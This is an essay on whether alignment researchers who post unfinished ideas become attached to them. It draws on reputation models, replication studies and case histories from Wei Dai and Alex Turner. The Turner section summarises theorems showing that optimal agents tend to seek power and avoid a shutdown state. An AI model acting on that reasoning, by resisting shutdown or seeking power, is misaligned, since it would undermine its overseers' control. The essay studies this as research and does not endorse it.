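An able researcher's two readings agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a weak researcher it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. After two readings that agree, the readers' probability that Lind is able should therefore be

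0.82 / (0.82 + 0.52) ≈ 0.61.

Her readings disagree with probability 0.18 if she is able and 0.48 if she is weak, so after a reversal it should be

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) ≈ 0.27.

A reversal damages her reputation even if somebody later proves that her second answer was correct. An able researcher goes from wrong to right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a weak one with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the probability that she is able is again 0.27. The proof doesn't raise this probability because it also confirms that her first answer was wrong.

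She could hide the second reading and repeat her first answer. She keeps the 0.61 unless the truth comes out, in which case she ends at 0.69 if the answer was right and at 0.06 if it was wrong, assuming that readers believed both reports. Admitting the change would leave her at 0.27, so repeating the first answer leaves her better off on average as long as she gives it more than about a 34% chance of being right. An author who cares only about her reputation might therefore keep defending a claim that she thinks is nearly twice as likely to be false as true. Many alignment questions concern systems that nobody has built, so the truth may take years to come out, if it ever does.

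Falk and Zimmermann worked out what happens when the audience knows that people do this. In their model, strong decision-makers know the right answer for certain and weak ones receive unreliable signals. Everyone chooses publicly, twice, and getting the answer right is worth 1. Let *α* be the share of strong people, *β* how much a person would mind if the audience were certain that they were weak, and *l* the probability that a weak person still gives to their first answer after seeing contrary evidence. There is an equilibrium in which the weak person repeats the first answer whenever

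*αβ* ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

The right-hand side is what the weak person loses by sticking to their first answer, because they are then right with probability *l* instead of 1 − *l*. The left-hand side is the reputation they save by sticking. Strong people never reverse in this model, so the audience concludes that anyone who reverses is weak. If everyone sticks to their first answer, the audience learns nothing from consistency, and its estimate stays at *α*.

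When *α* = 0.5 and the first and second readings are 60% and 80% reliable, a weak author whose readings conflict gives her first answer a 27% chance of being right. She will stick to it if *β* is at least 0.91, meaning that exposure as a weak researcher would hurt her at least about nine-tenths as much as being right is worth to her. If the second reading is 95% reliable, *β* has to be at least 1.71, because she needs a stronger concern for her reputation to stick to her first answer against stronger evidence. When the two readings are equally reliable, both answers are equally likely to be right, and the slightest concern for her reputation is enough.

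Their first experiment tested whether audiences reward consistency. Participants estimated how often the letter *e* appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Some of them competed in pairs for a €10 prize. Another participant awarded it after seeing only the gap between each competitor's two estimates, and earned more by picking someone who would do well on a third text. Three-quarters of those choosing picked the competitor with the smaller gap. The competitors evidently expected this, because their estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group where nobody was choosing. In that second group, more consistent people were also more accurate, which fits the link between consistency and skill that Falk and Zimmermann (2017) report in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*. The link disappeared among the competitors, who had a reason to fake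 consistency, so preferring the more consistent person was no longer a sensible rule.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates his information. Later he becomes too cautious and won't change his investments when he learns something new. An author who followed the same pattern would overclaim in the first post and then revise too little, and so would stay committed to a bolder claim than they believed at the start.

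These models assume that the question stays the same and that the audience can't see why someone changed their mind. Falk and Zimmermann point out that sticking to an old answer doesn't signal strength once everyone can see that circumstances have changed, which is why politicians work hard to explain what changed. If a commenter posts a new experiment, Lind can cite it and reverse her position with little harm to her reputation. But the flaw in her proposal was there from the start, and she could have noticed it. This probably makes mistakes in reasoning the hardest kind to admit, and much of what alignment researchers post is reasoning. Readers can make these mistakes easier to admit by expecting them in early posts, and authors can help by saying in advance that they often change their minds.

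### How working researchers revise

Most of the people in these experiments had no professional stake in the answers. Scientists might be more stubborn because they have careers to protect, or less stubborn because of their training.

McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, followed research psychologists before and after four large projects that repeated published experiments. McDiarmid's dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), describes 1,096 participants, who read summaries of the original results and then estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. After learning the replication results, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but by less than they should have according to a Bayesian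 model that took the new results at face value. They had predicted well how much they would change their estimates, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021).

McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that personal investment in an effect made people update less, so that shortfall may not be lock-in. Participants also didn't become more critical of a replication when it threatened what they already believed. They may just have considered the replications less reliable than the model assumed. Psychologists who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more.

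This study is the best evidence here against the attachment claim, but it tests only part of that claim. It had over a thousand participants and covered a limited set of findings, so few of them can have been judging effects they had published themselves. Changing a survey answer also exposes a researcher much less than posting a retraction under their own name. The study is therefore mainly evidence about what researchers come to believe, and provides hardly any evidence about what they are willing to admit.

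Later studies don't fill the gap. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023), Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues gave researchers descriptions of four experiments testing a theory, and the researchers' belief in the theory rose with the number of significant results. The theory wasn't their own, so this shows only that researchers respond to evidence when they have nothing to defend. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (2024), teams rated how plausible it was that religious people report higher well-being, before and after analysing relevant data. Afterwards 45% found it more plausible, 10% found it less plausible, and 45% hadn't changed their rating. But nearly three-quarters of the teams had thought it likely from the start, and the four-point scale left them little room to raise their rating.

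Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues invited psychologists to write publicly about a finding of their own that they no longer trusted (*Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 2021). Contributors had to have lost confidence in their main result because of problems with the study's theory or methods, and to accept responsibility for the errors. Those who doubted a result only because other laboratories had failed to replicate it couldn't take part. The organisers wanted the cases that are most embarrassing to disclose, and offered a publication in return.

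The project's website got around 4,700 page views, and the public comments were overwhelmingly positive. Between December 2017 and July 2018, the project received statements about six studies. Seven more came in after the organisers posted a preprint and reopened the call. People evidently find it much easier to applaud self-correction than to do it, though most visitors may have had no finding that met the project's rules.

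The statements show how differently corrections can go. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published their data and code with a study of hormones and preferences for make-up. A colleague who wanted to use them for a workshop noticed a problem with the main analysis. After a couple of days of checking, they agreed that the key result no longer held up and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper. Christopher Chabris wrote that in a 1992 experiment on chess masters, he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding outlying data and kept an unusual one that favoured their hypothesis. His statement appeared at least 25 years later. Outsiders could find the first problem because the materials were public, but only Chabris and his co-author knew which rules they had tried.

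Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed researchers anonymously and concluded that such losses of confidence are surprisingly common but rarely made public. They recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, where people with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to answer, so we can't tell from the survey exactly how common these losses are. These researchers had stopped believing their results, so their earlier statements hadn't fixed their beliefs, but their published claims stayed the same. If forum authors behave similarly, many old posts may contain arguments for ideas that their authors have dropped without saying so, and readers who build on those posts would have no way of knowing.

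### Attachment to work that nobody has seen

Authors can also grow attached to an idea while working on it in private. Lind might be harder to persuade after six months alone with her proposal than if she had posted it in the first week, when she had spent only one evening on it. This may be the most serious objection to the attachment claim, since it is consistent with everything said above about commitment and implies that waiting causes commitment too.

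In a second experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, and paid them for accuracy. First, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long without writing anything. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615, and that such averages often come close to the truth. The real number was 3,000. Only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to it than the average was, so most of that group would have done better by adopting the average. But 28% of the group gave final estimates within 300 of the average, compared with 54% of those who had written nothing. The group's final estimates were also, on average, 512 peas further from the real number than the others' were.

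The experimenter knew those first estimates, so they weren't fully private. But Falk and Zimmermann (*Information Processing and Commitment*, 2018) again found that writing down an initial estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate, mainly because of an internal desire to be consistent. That desire could affect someone writing in a private notebook just as much as someone posting on a forum. If so, authors who have written a claim down gain little protection by not publishing it.

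In Tetlock and colleagues' study, by contrast, anonymous participants marked their positions first and their thinking was no simpler for it. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns how far people move towards new information and the second concerns how they reason before anyone has challenged them. Both studies took place within a single session, so neither tested the effect of months of accumulated effort, which is what the objection is mainly about.

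If working privately makes authors as reluctant to revise as posting does, *q* is the same either way, and posting is better whenever it makes someone more likely to find the flaw.

An experiment could test whether posting an unfinished idea makes its author more attached to it. Experimenters would randomly assign researchers with unfinished ideas to post them now or keep working on them in private. After six months, they would give everyone equally strong criticism, including some objections that independent experts consider sound and others that they consider mistaken. If posting increases attachment, those who posted should reject more of the sound objections. If they also reject more of the mistaken ones, they may simply have become harder to persuade of anything. Their persistence is justified if they reject only the mistaken ones. The experimenters would have to count ideas abandoned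 in private as revisions. They could separate the effect of writing from the effect of publishing by adding a third group, who write a complete post and show it to nobody.

None of the studies described here made that comparison. Tetlock and colleagues came closest. They randomly assigned people to state a position either anonymously or to someone they would have to answer to, but they measured how people thought, not whether they gave up their positions. The experiment would be hard to run on alignment researchers. If 60% of those who waited gave up a flawed claim and 45% of those who posted did (both figures are invented), the experiment would need about 170 authors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Alignment Forum had several hundred contributors in 2021, so the experiment would need most of them, or graduate students from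 a larger field.

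## Serial posts and what the record of revisions shows

Nobody has run that experiment, so the most direct evidence about alignment authors is what they have written about the same idea over several years. Much of it is in sequences. A sequence gives readers more chances to correct an argument than a single post does, but it also makes a late correction harder.

### What a series adds to a single post

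Suppose Lind plans a sequence of five posts, each of which depends on all the earlier ones being right. If each post has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake (an invented figure), her final conclusion has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of holding up. If she instead wrote each post on a separate question, each would have a 90% chance of holding up, and she could withdraw one without changing the others.

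Publishing in parts also gives Lind four gaps to change course. If readers have a 30% chance in each gap of reporting a mistake in the first post, the chance that no one has reported it by the time the fifth comes out is 0.7^4, or 24%. An author who publishes all five on the same day gets no warning before finishing. But the gaps help only if Lind reads the comments on each part before writing the next. The one-a-day schedule of the Alignment Forum's first sequences left almost no time to rethink anything.

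The audience shrinks as a series goes on. If 40 people read the first post and 70% of each post's readers go on to the next, about 14 read the fourth. If each reader has a 5% chance of reporting a given flaw, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87% for a flaw in the first post and 51% for one that first appears in the fourth. The readers who stay are probably the ones who liked the argument best, so they may also share more of the author's blind spots.

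The main ideas in long arguments tend to get names, which people repeat more easily than the arguments themselves. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, and Quintin Pope developed *shard theory*, which describes a trained system as having many separate impulses that different situations activate, instead of one overall goal. In October 2024 Turner wished they had called it the "shard frame", because the word "theory" had confused some people. He also wished he had set out the claims as explicit propositions, which are easier to criticise. By then he was running a mentorship group called Team Shard, so the name would have been awkward to change.

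### A series designed to be provisional

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, tried to reduce these risks by setting low expectations. In the introduction to his sequence *Alignment Stream of Thought*, he explains that he had many ideas he didn't want to share because he hadn't fully worked them out, but that writing and posting often helps him make progress. He warns that he is even more likely than usual to disown these posts later, and that they will be hard to follow because he is putting less effort into explaining the background. He hopes to distil the important points into clearer posts once he is less confused.

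*Alignment Stream of Thought* has ten posts. Several concern "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Others are about how a system might model the world imperfectly, or about human abstractions. Eight titles begin with the abbreviation ASoT, and four of those continue with "Some thoughts". Someone who follows a link to one of those eight posts will see a warning in the title that the ideas are unfinished, at least if they know what the letters stand for. Judging by the titles, most of the posts don't depend much on each other, so Gao could probably abandon one and keep the rest.

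At least two other authors copied the format. One started a second *Alignment Stream of Thought* after noticing that he spent far too long editing ordinary posts, much of it staring at the screen, unhappy with his framing. While editing, he kept having new ideas and squeezing them into posts on other subjects. He hoped that smaller, rougher posts would let him deal with one idea at a time. Another, who started a third *Alignment stream of thought*, wanted to be able to link to write-ups of his ideas even when they had reached a dead end.

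Gao seems to have been choosing between posting a rough idea and keeping it to himself, at least for the time being, which strengthens the case for posting. The rough format may still reduce the criticism he gets, because a busy expert has little reason to work through a difficult post that its author may soon disown.

The format's effect on authors' attachment to their claims is less clear. It should make a reversal less embarrassing, but Falk and Zimmermann's experiment with the bowl of peas suggests that writing down an answer can make people stick to it even when embarrassment isn't the main reason. Nobody seems to have checked whether authors abandon claims from such a series more readily than claims from their other posts.

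### When readers make up their minds first

In an EA Forum discussion connected with AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start working on AI safety, one author regretted posting his ideas when he did. He had written a sequence of posts using familiar concepts, partly to introduce the community to an outside researcher whose work he thought important. He had also warned readers not to jump to conclusions and explained why alternatives to alignment might make sense. None of this worked, and he concluded that he should have waited until he had a single explanation that people around him didn't find extremely unintuitive.

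He thought a post was likely to get dismissive comments if its author was unfamiliar, its reasoning took new and counterintuitive steps, and its conclusion was unpopular. An author could cope with any two of these, though it might be hard, but his own posts had all three.

The early posts may have fixed the judgement of his readers more than his own. This can happen even if the readers are quite reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of series by unfamiliar authors are worth reading. Half of the good ones have an unconvincing first post, as do 90% of the bad ones. After an unconvincing first post, the reader should put the chance that this series is a good one at

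(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12.

That may be low enough to make someone stop reading and miss the better explanation in part four. Readers don't have to come back, whereas an author has to read objections to answer them.

His account doesn't show that the readers were wrong. They may have understood the argument well enough and had good reasons to keep rejecting it. A fair test would be to give the later explanation, without naming the author, to new readers and to people who had dismissed the earlier posts. If the new readers found it much more convincing than the others did, the early posts probably did some damage.

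He became more selective about what he posted and had more one-on-one calls with established researchers, where there was more room to clarify and paraphrase. The calls may well get him better criticism of each idea, but he chooses whom to call, so he hears less from strangers.

### Wei Dai and updateless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT). He posted it because he saw little hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, would soon publish his rival proposal, timeless decision theory. One commenter complained that people were discussing Yudkowsky's theory as though it were real when outsiders couldn't read it. Yudkowsky published a paper on it in 2010.

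Dai imagined an AI that can inspect its own source code. Most theories would have it use its observations to work out what situation it is in, and then pick the best action for that situation. Dai's algorithm skips the first step. Given an input *X*, it considers all the programs it cares about, including any that describe the physical universe, and asks how they would run if it returned a particular output *Y*. It chooses the output with the highest value of

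Σ *P*_*Y*(*E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *E* is one way the programs could run, *U*(*E*) is how much the AI values that outcome, and *P*_*Y*(*E*) is the outcome's probability if the algorithm returns *Y*.

One of Dai's examples was *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if the AI would have paid after heads. The AI starts with $100. An algorithm that pays leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always leaves it with $100. Dai's algorithm pays, but an agent that sees heads and then considers only its present situation will refuse, because paying can no longer gain it anything.

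Dai acknowledged in the post that nobody knew how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, or how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. He called the use of expected utility a temporary placeholder.

Dai found the first serious bug in his proposal himself. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice started, he posted the proposal on 13 August 2009 and a correction on 18 February 2010. He had assumed that an algorithm choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, and then found an apparent counterexample.

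In a simple case that shows the difficulty, two copies of a program run separately, and one receives the input 1 while the other receives 2. Each outputs A or B, and they win $10 if their outputs differ. Neither copy has a reason to prefer one letter, so both may settle on A and win nothing. They would win every time if the program first chose a complete rule, such as "A for input 1, B for input 2", and then followed it.

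McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the corrected version formally. Before looking at its input, the algorithm considers every possible rule *f* for turning inputs into outputs and calculates

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability it gives to *E* if it follows *f*. It picks the best rule and applies it to whatever input arrives. McAllister cited both of Dai's posts, so in this case the correction reached somebody who was building on the idea.

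Later criticism is harder to follow because some of it was private. In April 2010, on a closed mailing list, the philosopher Gary Drescher raised a new problem about an agent that can simulate whoever is predicting it. Vladimir Slepnev posted it publicly in May 2011. Dai proposed another version of his theory on the same list in 2011, and it first appeared publicly in a post by Slepnev in September 2013. Slepnev's posts came about one year and two years after the private messages, so we can't tell from the delays between public posts how long an author took to change his mind.

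On 13 September 2023, Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. MIRI had presented its own variant, functional decision theory, as a clear advance, and Dai suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had instead presented this line of work as revealing new puzzles. He listed seven puzzles, most of them wide open as far as he knew, and said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

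One puzzle involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. In the population, 90% are updateless agents, who all make the same choice. The rest follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and they always defect. Players can't tell which kind of agent they face. The updateless agents cooperate because this earns them $1.80 on average, against $1 if they all defected, but the causal agents average $2.80. A causal agent therefore has no reason to want to become updateless, so Dai asked why anyone should call the updateless theory a clear advance.

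No single comment or discovery seems to have caused this change. In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai explained that the theory had at first looked like a clear advance because it elegantly solved several problems, and nobody yet knew that the open problems would stay open for so long. He had pointed out some of those problems in 2009 but later came to think they were harder than he had first estimated. The fourteen years between the posts are poor evidence of lock-in, since persisting was reasonable while a solution still seemed likely, and he may have had doubts long before he wrote about them.

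In the same discussion, he wrote that, on second thought, his complaint about MIRI was probably unfair, because MIRI had sent him drafts to review and he didn't think he had objected to how they presented the theory.

The same thread contains a quicker correction by another researcher, who was developing a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism. The commenter claimed that these agents would reach an efficient outcome in games like the prisoner's dilemma, one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Dai asked for more detail. While working through an example, the commenter realised that some of the claims were wrong, and that three sufficiently different agents might all end up defecting. The commenter began correcting the mistake before anyone else identified it, apologised for being "overeager to share something half-baked", and added notes to the earlier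 comments. Neither researcher changed their general view. The commenter still thought the intuition behind UDT was largely right. Dai remained doubtful because, in his experience, approaches that look close to solving a philosophical problem usually run into new difficulties.

In a later exchange, another writer told Dai that he was productive partly because he was willing to share half-formed ideas and improve them. Dai agreed that this was fine, provided authors avoid seeming too confident and speak up when others take the ideas too seriously. He gave his own 2009 post as an example, calling it "very informal" and saying he had failed to anticipate many problems people found later.

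When a writer later points out problems with a post, not every reader hears about them. People linked to *Towards a New Decision Theory* within a week of its publication, and again in March 2026. Dai added a link to the theory's wiki entry at the end of the post, but no warning about the bug. His later doubts have had some influence, though. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* cited them in arguing that it would be risky to tell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to follow functional decision theory exactly.

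### Alex Turner and power-seeking

Many arguments about AI risk rely on the premise that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with most goals. In 2019 Turner, then a PhD student, set out to prove a version of this in the post now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a simple model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. An *optimal policy* always picks actions that maximise total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Turner assigned rewards to the states at random, to represent all the goals an agent might have, and measured how well an optimal agent would do on average from each starting point. He wrote the result in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense:

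POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future reward. The factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose one of *n* states to stay in permanently. Its best option will be worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. With one option it gets 0.5, and with three it gets 0.75, so having more options means more POWER. Now suppose an agent that cares a lot about the future can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. That state has the highest reward for only 1% of randomly chosen goals, so the optimal policy avoids it for the other 99%.

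The original title claimed that seeking power was "provably" what most goals recommend. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out a problem with how Turner interpreted his theorem, which he discussed in a follow-up post. In his example, trade school gives someone more POWER than college, but college is the better choice for most goals. This can happen because a state that offers many options may be too far out of the way to be worth reaching.

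Turner later rewrote the post completely for LessWrong's review of posts from 2019, and thanked Kosoy and several others for their feedback. The new version replaces "provably" in the title with "often", includes a case where about 91% of goals, drawn from one particular distribution, favour the path with less POWER, and gives conditions under which the original claim does hold. Public criticism evidently improved the work, and Shah, one of the critics, became a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions.

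The frequent revisions also wasted some critics' time, because criticism of a changing series can be out of date before anyone posts it. One reader went through the current public version of the paper and couldn't find the conditions promised in its abstract. Turner apologised and explained that in their discussion he had meant a much broader version, which he would put online in a few days.

Nobody had yet persuaded Turner that the whole approach was misguided. In a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the kind of AI people should want. But he cited the power-seeking paper as part of his support for this, so he evidently still thought the theorems were relevant.

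His larger change of mind came in 2022, after he and Pope went back over the usual arguments for AI risk early that year and found what he considered glaring problems. The theorems describe agents that maximise reward. Turner came to believe that training with reward needn't produce such an agent, because reward often mainly determines how strongly each example changes the system. A program rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze might learn to go to the corner where the exit usually was. The theorems would still be true, but they would be of little use for understanding the systems people train.

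Turner says the change came from rethinking the subject with a collaborator, and he doesn't credit a public comment. In his 2022 post *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he listed being distracted by social dynamics among his mistakes, including an effort to catch up with other thinkers. In the comments, a researcher asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner asked readers to imagine someone in the future saying that alignment might not have been solved without that work, and said this didn't sound realistic.

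On his public list of mistakes, Turner dates the realisation about reward to 25 July 2022 and says he had spent thousands of hours proving the theorems. He had finished his PhD by then, which may have made the change easier to announce or just given him time to write about it, but we can't tell which from the dates.

On 16 May 2023, almost ten months later, he put a warning at the top of the old post. He still found it beautiful and technically correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't already absorbed his later argument about reward. He also added disclaimers to the paper. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so it would stop misleading people. Turner was plainly attached to this work and still criticised it, so fondness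 for an idea doesn't have to stop an author from revising it.

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a similar conclusion. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he argued that such theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking on which arguments for an existential catastrophe depend. His paper came out after Turner's warning, so it can't have prompted the warning.

Turner's doubts also made him hesitate to publish a second paper he had ready. Its theorems applied to many kinds of decision-maker, not only optimal ones. He thought it avoided much of the original mistake, but whenever he imagined posting it, he felt it would just make the confusion worse. He eventually published it. An author who worries that an earlier part has misled readers may hesitate to post the next part even if it is better.

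### A failed prediction about steering vectors

In another of Turner's mistakes, new evidence changed his mind more directly. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour, for example towards friendliness. Early in 2023, Turner's team found that a steering vector could stop a maze-solving program from going after cheese. After seeing this work on only a few mazes, he wrote that he was 60% confident the technique would be a big deal for language models. Many researchers took it up, and he later claimed credit for the prediction.

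He also expected steering vectors to make language models more truthful in general. At Google DeepMind, he and his colleagues tested this on the Gemini 1.5 models, and the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10% while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. When the team moved to a newer version of the models, prompting worked much better than before. The vectors no longer outperformed it, and the team ended the project.

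In his account of January 2025, Turner wrote that when the negative results began to come in, he "could feel the cope rising", meaning the urge to explain them away. He asked himself what hurt most and realised it was losing a bet. He made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about this direction and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right, and he found the rest easier after that.

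This is the only case here in which the author describes his own resistance to a correction. His public bet with a named opponent had made the result painful to accept, as the attachment claim predicts, but it also meant he could not honestly redefine what he had expected. He changed his mind about using steering vectors to raise benchmark scores, and took the result as only slight evidence against his broader ideas about how models work. That seems a fair reading of one result, since better prompting had caused the project to fail.

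### What prompted each change

| Claim | First stated | Revised in public | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best output for each input is enough (Dai) | August 2009 | February 2010 | His own counterexample |
| UDT is on the right track (Dai) | August 2009 | September 2023 | Problems that stayed unsolved |
| Infra-Bayesian agents reach efficient outcomes (a commenter) | In the thread under Dai's 2023 post | Later in the same thread | A request for details |
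| States with more POWER are the ones most goals favour (Turner) | 2019 | In a follow-up post | Comments from Shah and Kosoy |
| Optimal policies are a good guide to trained systems (Turner) | 2019 | July 2022 | Rethinking with Pope |
| Steering vectors make models more truthful in general (Turner) | 2023 | January 2025 | Failed experiments |

Comments helped most with fairly narrow claims that someone could check by working through an example. The writers gave up broader assumptions only after years, and no comment seems to have been decisive. That fits Shah's view that discussion often doesn't resolve computer scientists' disagreements until new evidence arrives. The pattern also suggests that posting early may be better for finding a bug in an argument than for learning whether the whole approach is worth pursuing.

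The slower changes aren't necessarily signs of attachment, because broad assumptions are also harder to test. To measure lock-in, we would need to know when each author had seen enough evidence to change his mind and how long he then took to change it. The delay seems to have been short for Turner's steering vectors, but nobody can say when the evidence on UDT became strong enough, or even whether it has.

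### Why these cases can't settle the question

A few examples of authors who changed their minds are almost no evidence about whether posting makes people stubborn, because such examples would exist either way. Suppose 300 authors have each posted a mistaken idea. If posting made most of them cling to it and only 5% publicly took it back, there would be 15 public reversals. If posting had no such effect and 40% took it back, there would be 120. A researcher who needed two good examples could find them in either case.

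Dai and Turner are also unusually easy to study. Turner keeps a list of his mistakes with dates, and Dai has been discussing the same theory on public sites since 2009. People willing to leave such a record probably mind being wrong less than most authors do, so if posting made other people more stubborn, these two might be the least likely to show it.

Some authors drop an idea without telling anybody, as the psychologists who lost confidence in their own findings often did. A collection of public reversals leaves these authors out, although some may have changed their minds very quickly.

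The record also lacks a comparison group. If Turner had kept the power-seeking work private until 2022, he might have become just as committed to it while writing his thesis, and Shah might never have had the chance to correct the first version. Or Turner might have noticed the problem with reward sooner because he spent less time answering comments. Yudkowsky did wait before publishing his decision theory, but he and Dai were different people with different theories, so comparing them wouldn't show what effect waiting had.

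The authors' explanations of why they changed their minds are uncertain too. Turner described his rethinking with Pope more than two years after it happened. A comment that annoyed him in 2020 could have helped lead to it, and he could have forgotten the comment and sincerely say that the idea came from somewhere else.

These cases rule out the strongest version of the attachment claim, that public authors can't give up ideas they have worked on for years. To better estimate how often authors give up such ideas, a researcher would need to choose the sample before knowing how the cases turned out. The researcher could list every sequence that began on the Alignment Forum in 2019, privately ask each author which of their main claims they still believe, and compare the answers with what the posts now say. This would show how many ideas authors had dropped without saying so, and how many old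 posts still carry no warning.

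## Models of early sharing and premature agreement

A group of researchers could settle on a position too soon even if no author grew attached to an idea. If they all read the same discouraging post in the same week, they may all drop an approach that deserved another year of work. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with computer simulations, and some results suggest that a group can do better when its members communicate less.

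### Zollman's model

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a 2007 paper by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Its first example has four medical researchers who disagree about whether a new treatment is better than the old one. They know how well the old one works, and using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Their credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

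Suppose the new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get a mildly disappointing result. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Once all four have heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher's credence has dropped from 0.66 to 0.46. They all return to the old treatment, and since using it gives them no evidence about the new one, they never switch back. If the optimist had known only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

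The full model repeats this over many rounds. Each simulated researcher starts with a random credence that the new method is better, and uses it in any round where that credence is above 0.5. They then update by Bayes' theorem on how often their chosen method worked and on the results of their neighbours in the network. A run ends when everyone is using the known method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. The known method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%.

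Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a cycle, each researcher hears only from the two people beside them. A wheel is a cycle with one member who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. He ran 10,000 simulations for each group size. Cycles settled on the better method most often and complete networks least often, but complete networks reached it much faster. He then tested every possible network of three to six people and found the same general pattern. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one link would have split the group.

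In a complete network, everyone sees a run of unlucky results at once and may abandon the new method. In a sparse network, a few researchers don't see those results and keep using the method, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. The network still needs some links so that these later results can reach the others.

Sparse groups also have this advantage only when the new method is better. When the known method is better, every group eventually settles on it, and sparse groups take longer. If one new idea in ten improves on existing work, limiting communication can protect the group in that one case but will delay it in the other nine.

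Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, gives the example of a 1954 study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist. Palmer examined stomach biopsies from over 1,000 patients, using a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well, and found no bacteria living there. Doctors largely gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about 30 years to recover. In Zollman's view, things might have gone better if fewer people had read the study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) uses digital text analysis to re-examine the received view that Palmer's study was the main reason doctors gave up the idea. If doctors had already been losing interest, the case is much weaker evidence that sharing the study widely did the damage.

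### Three researchers and one try each

A smaller case, with invented figures, shows the effect of pooling results. A known method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the new method's rate. Three researchers start with a uniform prior, treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tries, their estimate of the new method's success rate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Each researcher tries the new method once and gives it up if the estimate falls below 0.5.

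If they pool their results, they all give up when the three tries produce no success or only one. The probability of this is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.35.

If they work apart, each gives up after one failure, which lowers the estimate to one third. All three give up only if all three fail, which has probability 0.4³ ≈ 0.06. But the chance that at least one wrongly gives up is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78.

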